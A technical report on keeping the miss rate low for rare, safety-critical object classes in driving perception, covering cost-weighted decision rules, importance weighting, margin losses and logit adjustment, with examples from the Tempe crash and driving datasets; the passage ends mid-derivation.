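# Bounding the miss rate of rare, safety-critical classes in neural classifiers for driving

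## What recall means for a rare class in driving perception

An automated vehicle uses neural networks to turn the output of its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of labelled objects, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic cones. Planning software then predicts what each object will do, partly from its label. Some of the labels that matter most for safety, such as wheelchair user or ambulance, are very rare in the data. A network can label nearly every object correctly and still get most members of such a class wrong, because so few objects belong to it.

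Recall is the share of a class's members that the classifier assigns to that class, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Researchers have developed several methods to keep the miss rate of one chosen class low, and some guarantee that it stays under a limit. This report calls the chosen class the critical class (statistics papers usually number it class 0).

### From an image crop to a class

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a non-linear function to them. The last layer produces one number per class, z₁ to z_K, and a function called softmax usually turns these into positive scores that add up to one:

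p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

By default, a classifier picks the class with the highest score, but this is only a convention. Suppose it scores a crop of a wheelchair user 0.50 for "adult", 0.35 for "wheelchair user" and 0.15 for everything else. The default rule labels the crop "adult". A rule that picks "wheelchair user" whenever that class scores above 0.3 labels it correctly, using the same network. Changing this 0.3 threshold requires no retraining.

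Training usually adjusts a network's weights to reduce cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the score the network gives the correct class, averaged over all training examples. A class with one example in a thousand therefore contributes one term in a thousand to that average. The loss also doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. In an example from *Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles* (Alpizar Santana, 2022), ordinary training treats misreading a 30 km/h sign as 130 km/h the same as misreading it as 20 km/h.

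Real driving systems mostly run detectors, which find objects as well as label them, and a detector may never propose a box around an object. The error measures are easiest to explain when the objects have already been cropped from the image.

### The basic error measures

Take 10,000 crops, of which 100 show a member of the critical class, and a classifier that produces these counts:

| | Assigned to the critical class | Assigned to another class | Total |
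|---|---|---|---|
| Critical class | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Everything else | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is 95/100, or 0.95, and the miss rate is 0.05. The false alarm rate, the share of other inputs that the classifier wrongly assigns to the critical class, is 99/9,900, or 0.01. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 95/(95 + 99), or about 0.49.

Accuracy, the share of all crops with the right label, is 98.96%. A classifier that never assigns anything to the critical class would score 99.00% on the same crops, even though its recall is zero. If the class made up one input in a thousand, that classifier would score 99.9%. High accuracy therefore carries almost no information about performance on a class this small.

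Recall counts every member of the class equally. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, point out that missing a pedestrian who is about to cross in front of the car is an imminent danger, while missing one far down the street does not yet affect the driving. With a recall of 0.95, the missed 5% could all be close to the car. Recall also counts all wrong labels equally, so a wheelchair user labelled "adult" is a miss even though the car may well brake for an adult.

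### How rarity lowers precision

Recall and the false alarm rate each describe one row of the table, so neither changes when the critical class becomes rarer. Precision mixes the rows, and it does change. If π is the share of inputs that belong to the critical class, R the recall and F the false alarm rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With recall R = 0.95 and false alarm rate F = 0.01, precision is about 49% when the class is 1 input in 100 and about 9% when it is 1 in 1,000. Precision falls, even though R and F are the same, because there are about ten times as many other inputs for each real member of the class, and 1% of them still set off an alarm. Raising precision to 50% at 1 in 1,000 would take a false alarm rate of about 0.00095, less than a tenth of the original rate.

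In a car, a system that classifies 100 crops a second with a false alarm rate of 0.01 produces about one false alarm a second. Consecutive frames show mostly the same objects, so the alarms would come in clusters, and software that tracks objects over time can filter out some of them. But a car that brakes for every false alarm is undrivable, so engineers make the system slower to act, a response that played a part in a fatal crash.

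### What classification did in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV running Uber's developmental driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows, from the vehicle's data, that the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph, and the software labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds the label, now from lidar, became "other", meaning an unknown object. It returned to vehicle at 4.2 seconds and switched several times between vehicle and other, then became bicycle at 2.6, other at 1.5 and bicycle again at 1.2.

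The labels led the software to mispredict her path. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and mostly predicted that she would stay where she was. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency, but it was designed to wait a full second before braking, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

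This was a miss in the strict sense, because the sensors detected a person and the software assigned her to other classes. However, pedestrians are a common class, not a rare one. It is also unclear whether the right label would have saved her. The design made no allowance for jaywalking, although the software could sometimes predict a midblock crossing from a person's speed if it kept the pedestrian label. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber later simulated the scene with newer software, which labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version also predicted her path correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the label alone helped.

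Uber dropped action suppression after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Misses can still happen with a person in the loop. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car prompted a remote worker to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No" and the car drove past, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash. Waymo had announced a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles a month earlier, after a series of such incidents, and in November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator was still examining whether the software recall had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates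 if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

### How few examples the datasets hold

nuScenes, a widely used research dataset from drives in Boston and Singapore, gives a sense of the numbers. Its data card, *NuScenes Dataset*, lists 1,166,187 boxes that human annotators drew around objects. The right-hand column shows how the detection benchmark in *nuScenes* (2020) treats each class.

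| Class | Boxes | One box in | In the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 2.4 | scored as car |
| Adult | 208,240 | 5.6 | scored as pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | 564 | scored as pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 1,088 | not scored |
| Police vehicle | 638 | 1,828 | not scored |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 2,318 | not scored |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | 2,952 | not scored |
| Ambulance | 49 | 23,800 | not scored |

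A detector can rank first on this benchmark without recognising a single wheelchair. The collectors chose routes partly to capture rare classes, so these classes probably appear less often in an ordinary drive than in the dataset. Box counts also overstate the number of distinct objects, because annotators labelled two frames a second in 20-second scenes. One ambulance can supply about 40 boxes, so all 49 ambulance boxes could come from as few as two vehicles.

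*ROAD* (2021), another driving dataset, counts tracks (one object followed through a video) as well as boxes, which shows how often boxes repeat the same object. Emergency vehicles account for 352 of its 559,142 boxes, and those 352 come from four tracks. None of the four is in the test set, so nobody can measure recall on emergency vehicles there.

Some classes remain rare even when datasets are pooled. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven datasets and had annotators search every image for 90 rare classes, which took eight months and more than a minute per image. In the 344,966 images set aside for training and validation, each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 images, and some appear in fewer than 50. Data on people who use mobility aids is especially scarce. *PMMA* (2026), which presents a dataset of them from Montreal, reports that no earlier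 public dataset filmed in real outdoor conditions covers wheelchairs, walkers and canes and also supports detection and tracking.

Detectors score much lower on rare classes than on common ones. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) retrained existing detectors on 18 nuScenes classes, including the ones the benchmark leaves out, in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, a study they have since extended. They report average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall on a scale from 0 to 100. CCF, a detector published in 2026, scores 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. The method from Ma, Peri and colleagues, which combines a lidar detector with a camera detector, scores 29.2 on the rare classes.

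Much of the shortfall comes from misclassification. Ma and colleagues found that, among objects the system had located, it most often confused rare classes with the dominant class of the same group, such as emergency vehicles with cars and police officers with adults. Replacing the camera detector's output with the true boxes raised the rare-class score from 29.2 to 73.6, while the common classes gained only about five points. The replacement also removed some spurious boxes, so not all of the gain comes from correcting the labels. Adding a separate classifier that worked on crops around the lidar boxes barely helped the rare classes (3.5 to 4.3) and lowered the overall score from 39.2 to 34.0, probably because a crop cuts away the surroundings.

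### A running example

A toy model makes the trade-off between misses and false alarms exact. A network gives each input a single score s. For background inputs, meaning everything outside the critical class, s follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). For the critical class it follows N(2,1). The critical class makes up 1% of inputs, and the classifier assigns an input to it when s exceeds a threshold t. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1), then

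miss rate = Φ(t − 2), false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

Raising t increases the first and lowers the second. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 of them critical, the expected counts are:

| Threshold t | Misses (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 2 | 4,950 | 2% |
| 0.36 | 5 | 3,576 | 2.6% |
| 1.00 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 2.00 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 3.00 | 84 | 13 | 54% |
| 3.30 | 90 | 5 | 67% |

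The last row shows the threshold with the fewest total errors, where an input is equally likely to belong to either class. The ratio of the two densities at score t is exp(2t − 2), and setting this equal to 99, the ratio of background to critical inputs, gives t = 1 + ½ ln 99 ≈ 3.30. At this threshold the classifier makes about 95 errors, compared with 100 for one that never raises an alarm, and it misses nine in ten critical inputs. These misses result from always choosing the more probable class when one class is rare and the scores overlap, not from a fault in the network. If only 1 input in 1,000 is critical, the same rule raises the threshold to 4.45 and misses more than 99% of critical inputs.

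Moving the threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other. Reducing both requires scores that separate the two classes better. At a miss rate of 5%, the false alarm rate is 36% when the two means are 2 apart, 8.8% when they are 3 apart, and 0.9% when they are 4 apart. The classifier in the confusion matrix, with a recall of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, corresponds to a separation of just under 4.

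There are three main approaches to the problem. Cost weighting makes a miss on the critical class count more than a false alarm, either in the training loss or in the decision rule. Margin methods train the network so that examples of the critical class lie further from the decision boundary than other examples do. Neyman-Pearson classification sets a maximum miss rate, α, for the critical class and minimises errors on the other classes subject to that limit.

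## Weighting errors by their cost

Cost weighting assigns a cost to each kind of error. Braking for a wheelchair user who isn't there jolts the car's passengers and may cause a rear-end collision, while failing to recognise one who is there may kill someone. Here a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs λ units. The size of the unit doesn't matter, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged.

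### The rule that minimises expected cost

Let p be the probability that an input belongs to the critical class, given what the sensors recorded. An alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Assigning the input to another class has an expected cost of λp. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

1 − p ≤ λp, or equivalently p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

If both errors cost the same, λ is 1 and the cut-off is one half. If a miss costs as much as 360 false alarms, the cut-off is 1/361, or about 0.28%. The classifier should then raise an alarm even when it is 99% likely to be false. According to *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the essence of the method is that it can be right to act as if one class is true when another is more probable.

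The rule picks the option with the lower expected cost for each input, so if the costs and probabilities are right, no other rule using the same information has a lower expected cost overall. It also makes the trade-off explicit, so anyone who thinks 360 false alarms are too many or too few to accept for one avoided miss can dispute the number. Picking the most probable class makes the same kind of trade-off with λ fixed at 1, which few people would defend for pedestrians.

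Costs can also differ from one pair of classes to another. If c(k′, k) is the cost of giving label k′ to a member of class k, the best label is the k′ with the smallest value of

Σ_k c(k′, k) p_k

The crop was scored 0.50 for "adult", 0.35 for "wheelchair user" and 0.15 for "something else". If labelling a wheelchair user "adult" costs 3, labelling any person "something else" costs 100, and every other error costs 1, the expected cost is 1.20 for the label "adult", 0.65 for "wheelchair user" and 85 for "something else". "Wheelchair user" is therefore the label with the lowest expected cost.

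Assigning consistent costs to errors is harder than it looks. Elkan gives the example of a credit-scoring dataset whose published cost is 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. In a car, the cost of a wrong label depends on what the planning software does with it, so an update to the planner can change the whole cost table. If the planner treats adults and wheelchair users identically, for example, confusing them has zero cost.

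### A fixed price does not fix the miss rate

In the running example, where the critical class makes up a share π of inputs, combining the rule with Bayes' theorem gives the threshold

t = 1 + ½ ln((1 − π)/(λπ))

| Share π | Cost of a miss, λ | Threshold t | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 0.35 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 360 | 1.51 | 31% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 3,630 | 0.35 | 5% | 36% |

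When the class becomes ten times rarer and λ stays at 360, the miss rate rises from 5% to 31%. The rule is still working as designed, because only ten of every 10,000 inputs now belong to the critical class, so a low threshold prevents far fewer misses but causes about as many false alarms. With the old threshold, the weighted errors would total about 3,790 units per 10,000 inputs, compared with 1,780 at the new one.

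A wheelchair user's chance of being missed, however, has risen from one in twenty to almost one in three, only because fewer other wheelchair users are on the road. The cost rule does not guarantee any level of recall. Any target miss rate corresponds to some λ, but that λ changes with the frequency of the class, as the last row shows, and the frequency differs between the road outside a hospital and a motorway.

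### Costs in street-scene segmentation

Some of the clearest driving experiments with such rules come from semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. In *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019) trained a network on about 20,000 of Volkswagen's annotated street images, which include motorways and country roads. Pixels showing drivable ground outnumbered pixels showing people by more than a hundred to one. The team kept the training unchanged and altered only the last step, which normally picks the class with the highest score. They divided each score by the frequency of that class at that position in the image, then picked the highest result. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood rule. It amounts to weighting errors on a class in proportion to how rare the class is.

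On 200 test images, the new rule raised average recall for segments showing people from 48.1% to 73.1% but lowered precision from 61.1% to 37.4%. The share of people the network missed entirely fell from 36% to 17%. The images contained 368 segments of people. The ordinary rule predicted 289 segments and the new rule predicted 857, many of them false.

In the running example, the maximum likelihood rule puts the threshold at 1, where the two densities are equal, however rare the critical class is. The miss rate therefore doesn't depend on the class's frequency, whereas with the fixed weight of 360 it does. But the resulting miss rate is 16%, which is determined by how much the scores overlap and not by what anyone considers acceptable. The rule also treats whatever is rare as important. In the Volkswagen images, pavements and traffic islands are extremely rare in the upper part of the frame,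 where the sky and buildings are. Dividing by their tiny frequency there scattered false pavement pixels across that area.

A second study from largely the same group set the costs by hand. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, took a network already trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, and compared three cost tables. One charged the same for every error. An "altruistic" table put the highest prices on overlooking people and other road users, and an "egoistic" one considered only the passengers. The costs were powers of ten up to 1,000, which the team chose ad hoc. For pixels showing people in the part of the image where the street usually is, the results were:

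| Cost table | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% |
| Equal costs | 94.98% | 89.87% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% |

The same network, with the same scores, misses about 0.2% or 30% of these pixels, depending on a table of error weights chosen by hand.

Weighting errors by cost raises an ethical objection, because assigning a cost to overlooking a person means assigning a cost to harming that person, and some moral philosophers refuse to weigh lives at all. Chan and colleagues quote Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which held that protecting individuals takes precedence over all utilitarian considerations. They note that a strict reading of this could require a cost table that never allows the network to mistake a human for something else. They also discuss judging a table by its consequences, or polling the public, whose answers would probably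 differ between cultures. They endorse none of these options, but argue that a network which outputs probabilities needs some decision rule, that every such rule involves weighing people against other things, and that the default rule does this with equal costs that nobody chose deliberately.

That reply seems right but incomplete. The strict reading would make λ infinite and the cut-off zero, so the classifier would label everything a person and the car could not drive. Declining to choose a value for λ therefore doesn't avoid the trade-off. But this doesn't mean anyone can defend a λ of 360 over 100 or 1,000, and in the running example a λ of 100 gives a miss rate of 16%, not 5%.

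### Weights in the training loss

Engineers more often put the costs into training, by multiplying each example's loss by a cost weight. In theory this gives the same decisions. Suppose inputs of a certain kind belong to the critical class with probability p, the network gives them a score q, and the loss on critical examples counts λ times. The average loss is

−λp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = λp/(λp + 1 − p). This score exceeds one half exactly when p exceeds 1/(1 + λ). A network trained this way can keep the ordinary cut-off, but its scores are no longer probabilities. Chan and colleagues give that distortion as a drawback of cost-based training.

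In practice, most weights come from class counts, not estimates of harm. Inverse-frequency weighting gives each class a weight proportional to 1/n, where n is its number of training examples, so every class has the same total weight in the loss. With two classes, this sets λ to (1 − π)/π, which is 99 for a class that makes up 1% of the examples, and again gives the maximum likelihood rule.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that such weights overcorrect on very unbalanced data, because a common class contains many near-duplicates. They picture a class as a space with room for N distinct examples. Each new example either falls wholly inside the region that earlier ones cover, and adds nothing, or falls wholly outside it, and adds 1. If E is the expected size of the covered region after n − 1 examples, the next one lands inside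 with probability E/N, so the expected size becomes 1 + βE, with β = (N − 1)/N. Starting from a single example, this adds up to the effective number

E_n = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β)

and the class-balanced weight is proportional to 1/E_n. Setting β to 0 removes the weighting, and letting it approach 1 gives inverse-frequency weights. The choice matters a great deal for the nuScenes counts, as the weight on one box relative to one car box shows:

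| Class (boxes) | Inverse frequency | β = 0.9999 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair (503) | 981 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Ambulance (49) | 10,068 | 205 | 21 |

The formula assumes the same N for every class because Cui and colleagues see no practical way to estimate N for each class. The formula also fits video data poorly. At β = 0.9999, the 49 ambulance boxes count as 48.9 effective examples, although they may show only two vehicles.

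Focal loss uses difficulty in place of class size. If p is now the score the network gives to the correct class, the loss is

−w(1 − p)^γ log p

where w is an optional class weight and γ is usually 2. An example scored 0.9 then keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, while one scored 0.1 keeps 81%. Detectors commonly use it because most candidate boxes show easy background, which would otherwise dominate training. It assumes that the examples worth learning from are those with low scores. As Cui and colleagues point out, difficulty has no direct connection to how many examples a class has, and stressing hard examples also stresses mislabelled ones. Nor does difficulty measure harm: without a class weight, an equally hard miss and false alarm count the same.

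### Weighting by danger instead of rarity

Lyssenko and colleagues modified the focal loss to account for potential harm. They gave each pedestrian in the training data a criticality κ between 0 and 1, with a two-thirds weight on the earliest time at which a collision could happen and a one-third weight on distance. They then changed the exponent in the loss from 2 to 2 − κ. If the network gives a pedestrian of the highest criticality a score of 0.9, the loss is ten times larger than with an exponent of 2.

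They tested two detectors on nuScenes and looked separately at pedestrians within 20 metres and 1.7 seconds of a possible collision. Recall for this group rose from 0.881 to 0.906 with the first detector and from 0.918 to 0.950 with the second, while overall precision barely changed. But the group contained only 159 pedestrians, so the detectors found only about four and five more of them, respectively. Using an exponent of 1 for every pedestrian did almost as well on the first detector (0.899) but much worse on the second (0.830). Using distance alone, without the collision estimate, matched the full method's recall for the group on both detectors.

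The same idea can be used to measure performance. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, define a safety-weighted recall in which an object's weight depends on its distance, how close it will pass and how soon. They weight precision in the same way, so a false alarm right in front of the car counts more than one far off. They ranked nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes under 1,500 settings of the criticality formula. The ranking differed from the standard one in 567 settings when a detection had to lie within half a metre of the true position, and in 1,425 when it had to lie within four metres.

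The choice of detector can depend on whether distant, harmless objects count in full, and on the weighting settings, for which there is no agreed standard. The recall formula adds up the criticality the detector estimated for the objects it found, then divides by the true criticality of all objects. A detector that exaggerates the danger from cars it finds can therefore offset the recall it loses on cars it misses.

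### Why weights can lose their effect in training

All these losses work only if a larger weight changes what the network finally learns. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 small images of each. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained the network with each weighting from nine random starting points for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. By the end, for most weightings, that number was indistinguishable from the number with no weighting.

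The networks had also come to label individual images similarly. For each of the 17 weightings, networks trained from nine random starting points voted on each test image's label, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed. With the weighting held fixed, 78% of the starting points agreed, so changing the weighting affected the labels no more than changing the random start did. The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, and when they fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases.

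In the experiment closest to the problem of a rare class, they removed part of one class from the training set and weighted the loss to compensate. The networks still favoured the larger class.

The explanation lies in the shape of cross-entropy. A large network can usually classify its whole training set correctly. From then on it can lower the loss further just by scaling up its outputs. Let r be that overall scale and m an example's margin, its distance from the decision boundary when r is 1. The example's loss is then roughly exp(−rm), and with a cost weight w it is

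w exp(−rm) = exp(−(rm − ln w))

A weight of 256 subtracts ln 256, about 5.5, from the exponent. This matters while rm is small, but becomes negligible as r grows without limit. The examples with the smallest margins then dominate the loss whatever their weights, and training approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain why weights can't move this boundary in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* A weight of 256 is equivalent to 256 copies of an example at the same point, and adding copies there doesn't change the distance from that point to any boundary.

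In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved the result for linear classifiers and found that convergence is very slow. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks as 1/log t after t training steps, so squaring the number of steps only halves the bound. They also showed that weights keep their influence when no boundary can separate the training examples.

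Both findings limit how far the objection applies. Byrd and Lipton had to train their paraphrase models with extreme weights for more than 100 passes before the models settled, while engineers normally fine-tune such a model for three or four. Lyssenko and colleagues trained with their safety-adapted loss for about four. Weights can have a large effect under ordinary training. Using images of skin lesions, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) found in *Risk-Calibrated Learning* that inverse-frequency weights lowered the share of malignant lesions classified as benign from 39.09% to 25.73%.

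Weighting can also reduce the targeted error while making something else worse. In *Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers*, Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson rated the risk of each confusion between ten classes of everyday images, then trained networks that were each weighted against one risky confusion. The average total of unacceptable risk was 5.45 for these networks, slightly higher than the 5.17 for unweighted ones. It fell well below 5.17 only when a search algorithm combined several networks, reaching 0.23 with ten.

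### Keeping the costs effective

One remedy is to stop the outputs from growing. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored part of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's tests. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't penalise large parameters, did not. The weights also kept some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, but lost it without the normalisation. Stopping training early also works. With L2 regularisation or early stopping, however, the trade-off between misses and false alarms depends on the penalty or the stopping time as well as on λ. An engineer who sets λ to 360 therefore can't tell what weighting the finished network reflects, and Byrd and Lipton found no principled way to choose these settings.

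Wang and colleagues replaced the exponentially decaying loss with one that falls off as a power of the margin, such as 1/(rm). Weighting a term by w gives w/(rm), so as r grows, every term shrinks by the same factor and the weights keep their relative effect. They tested the new loss on photographs of faces and on images of cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training but equal numbers in the test set. When the networks had fitted the training data completely, test accuracy was up to 9% higher with the new loss than with weighted cross-entropy. Early stopping improved results with both losses.

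With this remedy, the weight becomes a tuning parameter and no longer represents how many false alarms a miss is worth. In the simplified linear setting that Wang and colleagues analysed, the weight that provably gives low error is about the cube of the class imbalance. For a ratio of ten to one, that is about 1,000, whereas the standard calculation gives 10. In their experiments with neural networks, they raised the standard weights to the power 1.5 or 2, using the largest exponent that kept training stable.

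The remaining option is to leave the costs out of training and apply them to the trained network's scores, as Chan and colleagues did in their segmentation studies. Elkan recommended this in 2001 for the methods of the time, arguing that rebalancing the training data had little effect on them. Training can't weaken the effect of costs applied after it ends, and λ keeps its meaning.

This only works if the scores are accurate probabilities, and at λ = 360 they must be accurate around 0.28%. An input with a true probability of 1% should set off an alarm, since the expected cost is 3.6 units for dismissing it and 0.99 for an alarm. But if the network scores it 0.1%, the rule dismisses it. In the running example, a network that puts the odds of the critical class ten times too low would raise the threshold from 0.35 to 1.51 and the miss rate from 5% to 31%, the same effect as a tenfold drop in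 frequency. Training that keeps scaling up the outputs tends to produce such errors, because it drives scores towards 0 and 1. For naive Bayes classifiers, a simple statistical method that usually ranks inputs in the right order but often gives probabilities that are too extreme, Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment instead of calculating it from the costs.

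## Giving rare classes a wider margin

A network that fits its training data perfectly tends towards a decision boundary midway between the nearest examples of the classes it separates, however heavily its loss weights errors on the rare class. Margin methods move that boundary away from the rare class.

The reason to move the boundary towards the adults is that a small sample leaves out more of its class's variation. A training set with 10,000 adults covers most of the ways adults look to a camera, so a new adult will usually resemble one of them. A hundred wheelchair users cover much less of their class. The next one may have an unusual chair or face away from the car, and so fall outside the region those examples cover. A midway boundary therefore misclassifies a larger share of new wheelchair users than of new adults. Moving it towards the adults adds few errors on adults, because the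 many adult examples show where that class ends. We can make this argument without estimating how many false alarms a miss is worth.

### The fourth-root margin

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, turned the argument into a formula. An example's margin is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score. A class's margin γ_j is the smallest margin among its n_j training examples. If the network classifies all its training examples correctly, then with high probability

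error on class j ≲ (1/γ_j) √(C/n_j) + (log n)/√n_j

Here n is the total number of examples, C measures the complexity of the functions the network can represent, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The bound is higher for a small class, and a wider margin lowers it.

With two classes, shifting the boundary without turning it adds to one margin exactly what it takes from the other, so γ₁ + γ₂ stays constant. Without the second term and the common factor C, the two bounds add up to

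1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

Setting the derivative to zero gives γ₁²√n₁ = γ₂²√n₂, and so

γ₁/γ₂ = (n₂/n₁)^(1/4)

Each class's margin should be proportional to the inverse fourth root of its number of examples. If a common class has 10,000 examples and a rare class has 100, the rare class's margin should be 100^(1/4), or about 3.2, times as wide as the common class's, which gives it 76% of the gap. If the gap has width 1, moving the boundary from the midpoint to this position lowers the rare class's term in the sum from 0.20 to 0.13 and raises the common class's term from 0.02 to 0.04.

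This result depends on counting the two classes' errors equally. If each class's error counts in proportion to its size, the same calculation gives margins proportional to n^(1/4), so the common class gets the wider margin. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) likewise reports that its margins for ordinary misclassification conflict with those of Cao and colleagues. The method therefore involves a judgement about how much each class matters, even if nobody states it explicitly. The exponent is also uncertain. Cao and colleagues say that their bound may not be tight, and that if the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, the exponent becomes one third. The ratio would then be 4.6.

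Their loss, LDAM, subtracts the margin from the correct class's score during training:

−log [ exp(z_y − Δ_y) / (exp(z_y − Δ_y) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j)) ], with Δ_j = c/n_j^(1/4)

The score for the true class y has to exceed the other classes' scores by about Δ_y before the loss becomes small. Cao and colleagues used the same formula for many classes, although they derived it only for two. They usually set the constant c so that the largest margin was 0.5. They also found that LDAM worked best when training was unweighted until the learning rate dropped and then used inverse-frequency class weights.

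In one test they trained a network to sort film reviews into positive and negative after removing 90% of the negative reviews from the training set:

| Training | Error on negative reviews (rare) | Error on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 2.9% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 42.1% | 5.2% |
| LDAM with late weights | 30.8% | 4.9% |

One experiment used a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The average error was 29.6% with ordinary training, 26.7% with LDAM alone, 25.1% with late weights alone and 23.0% with both. Late weights with the same margin for every class gave 24.9%, so unequal margins accounted for about two percentage points of the improvement.

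### Correcting scores for class frequency

Logit adjustment also favours rare classes, by applying the maximum likelihood rule that Chan and colleagues used on street scenes. That rule divides each class's probability by π_y, the class's share of the data. A logit is a network's raw score for a class, before softmax. Logits behave like logarithms of probabilities, so the division becomes a subtraction, and the rule chooses the class with the highest

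z_y − τ log π_y

with τ = 1. Other values of τ make the correction stronger or weaker.

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) also builds the correction into training. It adds log π_y to the logit of each class y inside the loss, which favors common classes, so the network must learn to score rare ones higher to compensate. It omits this term at test time. This gives class y a margin of log(π_k/π_y) against class k. With the nuScenes counts, an ambulance gets a margin of 9.2 against cars but only 2.6 against police vehicles, which are also rare. LDAM, in contrast, gives a class the same margin against every other class.

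With unlimited data, minimising this loss also minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the classes' error rates. LDAM has no such guarantee. Menon and colleagues tested both on two overlapping Gaussian clouds, with 5% of the examples in the rare one. Logit adjustment came close to the best possible boundary and LDAM did not. They also compared balanced errors on the unbalanced CIFAR-10 and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species:

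| Method | CIFAR-10 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% | 38.7% |
| LDAM alone | 26.7% | 35.4% |
| LDAM with late weights | 23.0% | 32.0% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 22.6% | 34.0% |
| Logit adjustment during training | 22.3% | 33.6% |

Subtracting a constant from each logit of a trained network did almost as well as retraining it. With the best value of τ, the error on CIFAR-10 fell further, to 19.1%. Menon and colleagues say τ needs tuning because a network's scores can be poor estimates of probability.

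But the guarantee no longer holds when τ is tuned inside the loss. In *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove that the logit-adjusted loss is consistent with the balanced error only at τ = 1. Even at τ = 1, for a given excess training loss, their bound on the excess balanced error grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the share of the rarest class. For an alternative that combines class weights with class-specific margins, the bound grows as 1/√p. If the rarest class makes up one example in a thousand, these factors are 1,000 and about 32. In their experiments, a generalised logit-adjusted loss did slightly better on common benchmarks, and the alternative did slightly better under heavy imbalance.

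### Why additive corrections fade and multiplicative ones last

Additive corrections fade for the same reason as cost weights: the network keeps scaling up its outputs after it has fitted its training data. If r is again the scale of the outputs and m an example's margin at scale 1, the loss with a cost weight w, an additive correction a and a multiplicative factor Δ is roughly

w exp(a − Δrm) = exp(−(Δrm − a − ln w))

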